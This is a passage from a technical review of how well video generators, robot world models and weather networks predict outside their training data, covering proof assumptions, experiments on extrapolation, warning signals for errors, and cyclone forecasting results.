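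The assumptions also exclude scenes with several possible futures. Suppose a video shows an empty street, and in the next chunk a car either drives into view or does not. Call these two chunks z and z′. Since both follow the same empty street, the first assumption places R(z) and R(z′) within 2ε_R of each other. By the second assumption,

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2C·ε_R.

If the two chunks are a distance 1 apart and C is 1.1, the theorem applies to this street only if ε_R is at least 0.45. With a smaller ε_R, a generator that continues the empty street could have a cycle distance close to zero even when a real car drives past.

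Different pasts can also lead to the same present. A ball at rest on the floor may have rolled in from the left or the right, and a chunk in which nothing moves doesn't show which. Su and colleagues accept that their method fails for such processes and give text and financial markets as examples, but they treat natural video as reversible. Everyday video often isn't reversible, because friction brings objects to rest and objects leave the camera's view.

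The experiments do not test the bound. On VBench, a benchmark of visual quality and agreement with the text prompt, *Cycle-World* scored 84.4 out of 100 for five-second videos and 82.9 for one-minute videos. LongLive, the generator it is based on, scored 83.7 and 82.6. In a separate test of one-minute videos, the share of sampled clips that an automatic judge rated physically plausible rose from 59 to 71 per cent. Neither test compares a generated video with what would really have happened.

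### What a proof about a visual model covers today

A provable statement about a visual model has to name the object it describes, the inputs it covers and the assumptions it needs.

| Work | Object | Inputs covered | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | A controller connected to an image generator | Every starting state in the decided boxes, for 20 steps | The equations of motion are correct |
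| Akinwande and colleagues | A controller connected to an image generator | Every starting state in the cells proved safe, with every listed combination of conditions | The equations of motion are correct |
| Seo and Bajcsy | The encoded outcomes of a robot's actions | A new trajectory, with a chosen probability | The new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration data |
| Su and colleagues | The latent distance between a generated video and the true one | Any video that meets the assumptions | The reverse model is accurate on the true video and keeps different chunks apart |

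To apply the results in the first two rows to a real vehicle, an engineer would also have to assume that the controller responds to generated images as it does to camera images. For the third row, the assumption would be that the encoder preserves everything relevant to safety. The result in the fourth row comes closest to bounding a video model's error in an unfamiliar scene, but it assumes a similar bound for the reverse model.

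## Measured errors of video and weather models outside their training data

Nobody has proved a useful limit on the error of practical-sized video generators and weather networks in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers instead measure the error by leaving some conditions out of the training data and testing the trained model on them.

One bad case refutes a claimed bound, but good results limit the failure rate only for the conditions tested. For example, if a model passes 256 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate under the conditions of those trials is below about 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

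### Simulated balls outside the training range

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which dates from 2024. The researchers trained video generators on a simulated two-dimensional world in which coloured balls roll at constant speed, collide or fall. The simulator provided the exact outcome of every scene, and the researchers chose which speeds and sizes appeared in training. Each model received the first three frames of a clip, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. The researchers then calculated the balls' velocities from the generated pixels and compared them with the true ones.

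For a single rolling ball with a speed and size from the training range, the average velocity error fell from 0.022 to 0.012 as the model grew from 22 million to 310 million parameters and the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos. Recovering velocities from the true videos gives an error of 0.010, so the largest model's error was close to that of the measurement itself. Outside the training range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data did not steadily reduce the error there. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

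The models predicted much more accurately within gaps in the training data than outside its range. Kang and colleagues removed square blocks of speed combinations from the middle of the training range for collisions. Errors inside even large gaps stayed close to the errors on combinations the models had trained on, but errors outside the range were large.

A model could still predict badly when a test case lay between its training examples. When a model was trained on a single ball moving only at speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, it failed in the wide gap between those ranges, and the generated ball drifted away from its speed in the first frames. With a narrower gap, most predictions were correct. How wide a gap a model can predict across therefore depends on the task and has to be measured for each one.

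Several tests suggest that the models imitated the nearest training clip instead of applying a law of motion. In one, the training clips showed fast balls, half of them mirrored so that the ball moved left. When given a slow ball moving right, the model sometimes made it reverse direction after the third frame. In another, all the training balls were red and all the squares were blue. The model turned a blue ball into a square and a red square into a ball. When two properties conflicted, the models tended to keep colour over size, size over speed, and speed over shape.

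New combinations of familiar objects were easier. In a simulator with eight types of object, each scene contained a red ball and four of the types, which gives 70 possible combinations. Human raters judged 67 per cent of the generated videos of unseen combinations abnormal when training covered 6 combinations, 18 per cent when it covered 30, and 10 per cent when it covered 60. For combinations seen in training, the share was 2 or 3 per cent in all three cases. The number of training videos rose along with the number of combinations, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

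### What later models have changed

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (November 2026), Sethi, Zeng and colleagues trained still-image generators from scratch on simple shapes, with the desired size, position, angle or number given as an input. Models performed better when they saw many combinations of properties a few times each than when they saw few combinations many times.

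Going beyond the training range remained difficult. The images are 64 pixels wide, and "between" means values inside the training range that did not appear in training.

| Property | Training range | Tested outside | Correct between | Correct outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of a circle | 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 97% | 52% |
| Position of a circle | Up to 18 pixels from the centre in each direction | At least 4 pixels further out | 97% | 30% |
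| Angle of an arrow | 45° to 315° | The remaining angles | 100% | 68% |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | Not applicable | 53% |

For size, every trained model still succeeded at a radius of 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images changed the results outside the training range by no more than chance variation. A larger network did not consistently help either. Switching to a U-Net architecture raised accuracy for counting to 80 per cent but lowered it for angles to 11 per cent.

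At every radius outside the training range except 1 pixel, the models generated circles that were closer to the requested size than the nearest training size was. The models thus extrapolated a little before they failed, which partly counters Kang and colleagues' account that they copy individual training examples.

In their experiment with angles, Sethi and colleagues trained the same network ten times, changing only the random seed. All ten versions were correct at every angle inside the training range. Outside it, four had an average error below 2 degrees, three had errors of 8 to 15 degrees, and three had errors above 30 degrees. A test inside the range cannot distinguish the good versions from the bad ones, so a developer who trained the network once would not know which kind they had. The ten results are a small sample from the learnability distribution that Göring and colleagues defined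 for dynamical systems.

Users can ask large pretrained video generators for particular physical conditions. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested whether the motion in a generated clip matches the request. They requested a value for a quantity such as the strength of gravity, tracked the moving object in the clip, and fitted the law of motion to find the value the clip shows. On videos from an ordinary simulator, this procedure recovered the requested gravity almost exactly.

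The tests covered three open generators, all first released in 2023 or 2024. In two of them, the random seed determined the physics, and the requested values had no measurable effect. CogVideoX showed thrown objects moving in smooth, well-formed arcs, but for each seed, gravity stayed the same as the requested value ranged from 5 to 15 metres per second squared. DynamiCrafter's balls bounced with almost no loss of energy, whatever bounciness was requested, although only a quarter of its clips contained motion that the relevant physical law could describe.

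Averaging over seeds can hide this failure. If one seed always gives a gravity of 6 m/s² and another always gives 14, the average is 10, close to Earth's 9.8, but no clip has that value. A viewer who judges only whether the motion looks natural would also miss the failure. The test scenes were plain drawings, very different from the footage these generators learned from, so the failure may be less common in realistic scenes. Newer commercial generators may also do better, but these results are not evidence of that.

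Video generators may hold more information about physics than their videos show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that a separate program can determine from a generator's internal states whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the generator's output breaks the same physical laws. Plausibility is a weaker property than accuracy, since a ball can follow a plausible arc under the wrong gravity.

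### Robot world models under graded shifts

A world model with a small prediction error can still lead a planner to choose actions that fail. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduced software that changes the colours, sizes, shapes and physics of simulated tasks one at a time, so that different world models can be tested under the same shifts. Its main test is Push-T, in which a small pusher must push a T-shaped block to a target position. Under familiar conditions, planning succeeded in 94 per cent of cases with the world model LeWM, 92 per cent with DINO-WM and 78 per cent with PLDM.

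They then measured the prediction error in four settings, each further from the training data, with 256 trajectories per setting:

1. Expert trajectories from the training data.
2. Expert trajectories held out from training.
3. Trajectories with random actions.
4. Trajectories with random actions and changes to colour, shape, size, background and other properties.

The prediction error rose as the settings became less familiar. Within each setting, however, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped for both models tested, LeWM and PLDM, so the error was a poor predictor of whether a plan would work.

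Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, more than the size of the prediction error, cause plans to fail. Another explanation fits the same data. Their measure averages the squared error over a whole trajectory, but a plan may depend on a single detail, such as the angle of the block at the moment of contact. In that case, a small error in the angle ruins the plan even though a large error in the background would not affect it. Geng and colleagues found the same mismatch between pixel error and a controller's actions. A proven bound on the average error would help a planner only if it were smaller than the error that can ruin a plan.

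A separate test changed one visible property at a time. The table gives the percentage of plans that succeeded.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 51 | 20 |
| Colour of the pusher | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Colour of the block | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Colour of the background | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Size of the block | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Shape of the pusher | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Shape of the block | 12 | 14 | 8 |

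The success rates without any change are lower than in the first test, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Changing the background colour reduced LeWM's success rate from 51 to 6 per cent, although the colour does not affect how the block moves. PLDM's success rate did not fall when the pusher changed shape, but it was low when the pusher changed colour. Good results on one shift therefore do not predict results on another, even for the same model and task.

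World models trained on real robot video have a similar gap, which can be narrowed. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) trained world models on recordings of robot arms and tested them on recordings from other robot setups. Most video models use an encoder trained only to let a decoder reconstruct each frame. Scardecchia and Yang also trained the encoder so that a small network could predict the next latent state from the current one and the action (latent prediction) or, in another version, work out the action from two successive latent states (inverse dynamics). They let the decoder see an earlier frame too, so the latent state does not have to carry details that stay the same.

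The table gives the mean squared pixel error, multiplied by 1,000. Rollouts ran for up to six times as many steps as the training clips.

| Training of the encoder | Familiar setups | Other setups | End of the longest rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 14.3 | 36.2 | 47.9 |
| With latent prediction | 14.3 | 27.5 | 39.1 |
| With inverse dynamics | 13.1 | 27.9 | 39.4 |

Latent prediction left the error on familiar setups unchanged but reduced it by 24 per cent on unfamiliar ones, so a comparison using only familiar recordings would not have shown the improvement. More than half of the reduction came from the new decoder alone, so part of it reflects better rendering of unchanging details rather than better prediction of motion. The error on unfamiliar setups was still almost twice that on familiar ones.

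Scardecchia and Yang also had three robot policies act inside the models on 17 tasks and compared the simulated success rates with real ones. The correlation rose from 0.51 with reconstruction only to 0.62 with latent prediction, but the uncertainty in each figure is about 0.1, so the difference may be due to chance. The gain was much clearer, from 0.21 to 0.67, when the models generated each frame in two steps instead of ten to save computation.

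### Warning signals without a proof

If the error cannot be bounded, a signal that rises along with it would still be useful. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, propose three such signals, which need neither the true outcome nor any extra training:

- The round-trip residual is the change in a predicted latent state when the model decodes it into an image and encodes that image again.
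- Flow instability measures how much the prediction still changes during the last steps of generating a frame.
- Inter-seed variance measures how far predictions from different random seeds disagree.

They divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise all three even when the prediction is good.

Hansen and Wang trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and tested the signals on 9,000 held-out sequences from the same tasks. The rank correlation between each signal and the rollout error was about 0.80, where 1 means the signal and the error rank the sequences identically. They also tested how well the signals identify tasks on which the model fails outright. A common score for this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning value than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores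 0.5 and a perfect signal 1.

For tasks where the model's rollouts were no better than repeating the last frame, the signals scored 0.92 to 0.94, and the amount of motion in the scene alone scored 0.93. For tasks where the model largely ignored the actions, the signals scored 0.87 to 0.89, and motion alone scored 0.80. So the signals improved on motion alone for the tasks with ignored actions, but added almost nothing for the tasks with poor rollouts.

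These scores are for new recordings of familiar tasks. Hansen and Wang also held ten tasks out of training, and on those the squared error of the model's rollouts was about 17 times that of repeating the last frame. Much of this error began in the encoder and decoder, before any prediction. Given a frame from an unseen maze, the encoder and decoder could reproduce it with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data.

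The round-trip residual was high on the unseen tasks, averaging 3.9, and fell to about 1.1 after further training with 50 recordings per task, so it reflected the large change from unfamiliar to familiar tasks. It was less reliable for smaller changes. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the part of the model that predicts motion, using recordings of random actions, the squared rollout error fell by about a quarter, but the residual rose by about a tenth. They do not report how well the signals rank individual predictions within unseen tasks, which a user in a new environment would need to know.

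The retraining results support the conclusion that such failures come mainly from missing data. Retraining on recordings chosen to maximise the round-trip residual reduced the squared rollout error to about half that of repeating the last frame. It also raised planning performance from 0.28 to 0.33, on a scale where random actions score 0.12. Retraining on recordings from an expert controller gave 0.36. In both cases, the retraining improved the model on those ten tasks by bringing them into its training data.

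### A signal that can prove an error but not accuracy

*Hybrid Neural World Models* (Lakshmanan and Chopra, 2026) uses a signal with a clearer mathematical meaning. Its network takes a physical state and a time T and predicts the state after that time in one pass. The signal compares this prediction with the result of two successive predictions over T/2. Both routes lead to the same state in the real system, so if the two results differ, at least one is wrong.

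If L is the real system's Lipschitz constant over the time T/2, the triangle inequality gives

disagreement ≤ e₁ + L·e₂ + e₃,

where e₁ is the error of the single long prediction, and e₂ and e₃ are the errors of the two short ones. If L is 1 and the disagreement is 0.3, at least one of the three predictions must be off by 0.1 or more. A large disagreement is therefore proof of an error, as long as L is known.

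The inequality does not hold in reverse, so a small disagreement does not guarantee a small error. A network that always returns its input unchanged has no disagreement, and Lakshmanan and Chopra's networks learned to do exactly this when they were trained only to minimise the disagreement. A less artificial example is a pendulum model that has learned the straight-line law perfectly for every length of time. Its two half steps agree exactly with one full step even at the upright position, where the law is wrong.

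The signal worked well for some systems and poorly for others. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across six prediction times, counting the worst quarter of predictions as failures.

| System | Familiar conditions | Mild shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction fronts | 0.70 to 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Gas flow with shock waves | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
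| Ball bouncing in a box | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.68 to 0.96 | 0.44 to 0.88 |

For gas flow, the signal became more reliable under a strong shift, because the failures there were severe and easy to detect. For the bouncing ball with unfamiliar gravity and bounciness, the signal at one prediction time was worse than guessing. Lakshmanan and Chopra attribute this to the network miscounting collisions with the walls, which affected the long and short predictions alike. Training the network with three different seeds gave almost the same score, so the result was not an accident of one run.

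Under familiar conditions, the signal's average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the disagreement among three separately trained networks. Handing the quarter of cases with the largest disagreement to a conventional solver reduced the average error by 43 to 52 per cent. This fallback requires a solver for the system, which is usually not available for a camera scene.

A planner can also use a warning signal to avoid unfamiliar states. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained a second network to reproduce the latent states in the training data. This network reproduces unfamiliar states less accurately, so they penalise each plan according to the reproduction error. In simulated tasks, a robot arm ended closer to its goal than with the plain world model, by 7 per cent for a pile of small particles, 27 per cent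 for a rope and 42 per cent for a cloth. Each figure averages only five scenes and uses the best of four penalty weights. With the smallest weight, the result for the particles was worse than without a penalty.

Despite the title, the method proves no bound, and Jing and Boularias did not measure how closely the reproduction error follows the world model's true error. A similar score, based on distance to the training data, failed in planning tests by Tian and colleagues, which is a reason for caution.

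All of these signals depend only on the network and its inputs, so none of them would detect the pendulum's hidden spring. A high value is a good reason to distrust a prediction, but the law that produced the training data may no longer hold even when the value is low. The theorem by Fang and colleagues concerns a separate problem, recognising unfamiliar inputs.

### Storms and records absent from the training data

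Weather services already use learned simulators every day and find out the simulators' errors within days. Hsiang and colleagues' certificate for a weather model bounds the network's output but not its error, so forecasters also rely on measuring the error.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the closest equivalent of Kang and colleagues' experiment in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. Sun and colleagues trained several versions of the weather network FourCastNet on reconstructed global weather from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and another on the same data without the periods that had tropical cyclones of category 3 to 5, the three strongest categories. They tested both versions on category 5 cyclones from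 2018 to 2023.

The versions were about equally accurate for global weather overall, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the category 5 storms. Its training data included many weaker cyclones, but it did not extrapolate from them to stronger ones. An ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed this weakness, because strong cyclones are rare and cover very little of the globe.

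Further versions of FourCastNet were trained on data with strong cyclones removed from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions retained some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in that basin, apparently by transferring what they had learned from strong storms elsewhere, even though the location is implicit in the inputs. Cyclone physics is much the same in both oceans, so this resembles the equal errors that symmetry guarantees for an equivariant network. However, FourCastNet has no such guarantee for ocean basins, and the transfer was only partial.

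Sun and colleagues expect the result to hold for other weather networks because those networks learn in similar ways, but the team tested only FourCastNet. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) covers more models but removes nothing from their training data. It compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on heat, cold and wind that broke local records.

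The networks are more accurate than HRES on many standard tests, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at nearly all forecast lengths. The networks predicted too few records, and the ones they did predict were too weak. Their forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold, and the error grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

Training on squared error may also cause networks to underestimate extremes. As in the example of the egg, it favours an average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extremes it includes. A network trained this way would underestimate many extremes even if its training data contained similar ones. The FourCastNet experiment is better evidence about the effect of missing data, because its versions of the model differ only in which storms were in their training data.

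Newer models are very good at forecasting hurricanes. The US National Hurricane Center has used Google DeepMind's model since 2025, and the model's forecasts of storm paths in that year's Atlantic season were among the most accurate.

These results are compatible with FourCastNet's failure. A new season tests a model on storms that were not in its training data, but most of them resemble storms in the historical record. An average over the season also gives little weight to a single exceptional storm, and a good forecast of a storm's path does not imply a good forecast of its strength. Good results over a season are strong evidence that the model will be useful in similar seasons, but they set no limit on its error for a cyclone stronger than any in its training data. Retraining the model without the strongest storms, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet, would directly test whether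 it can forecast storms stronger than those it was trained on.
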